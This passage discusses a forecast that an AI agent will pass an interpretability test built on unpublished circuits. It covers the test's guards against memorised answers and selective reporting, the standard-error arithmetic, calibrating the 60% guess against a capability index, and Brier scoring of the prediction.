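The unpublished circuits, the single attempt and the fixed rule for choosing the model guard against memorised answers and selective reporting. The 2026 circuits had about two components each, so 40 circuits would have about 80. If component scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small compared with the gap between 0.59 and 0.75.

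The 60% is a guess, since the test has only been run with models available at one time and we don't yet know how fast scores grow. A forecaster could improve on it by running the test on older models and comparing their scores with the general capability index. They should also write down the score that the index predicts for the 2027 model, because only the difference between that score and the actual one adds information to a forecast that already uses general trends.

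The Brier score is a common way to score the probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The 60% forecast would score 0.16 if the agent passed and 0.36 if it failed, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so measuring it would take dozens of such predictions on different interpretability tasks.
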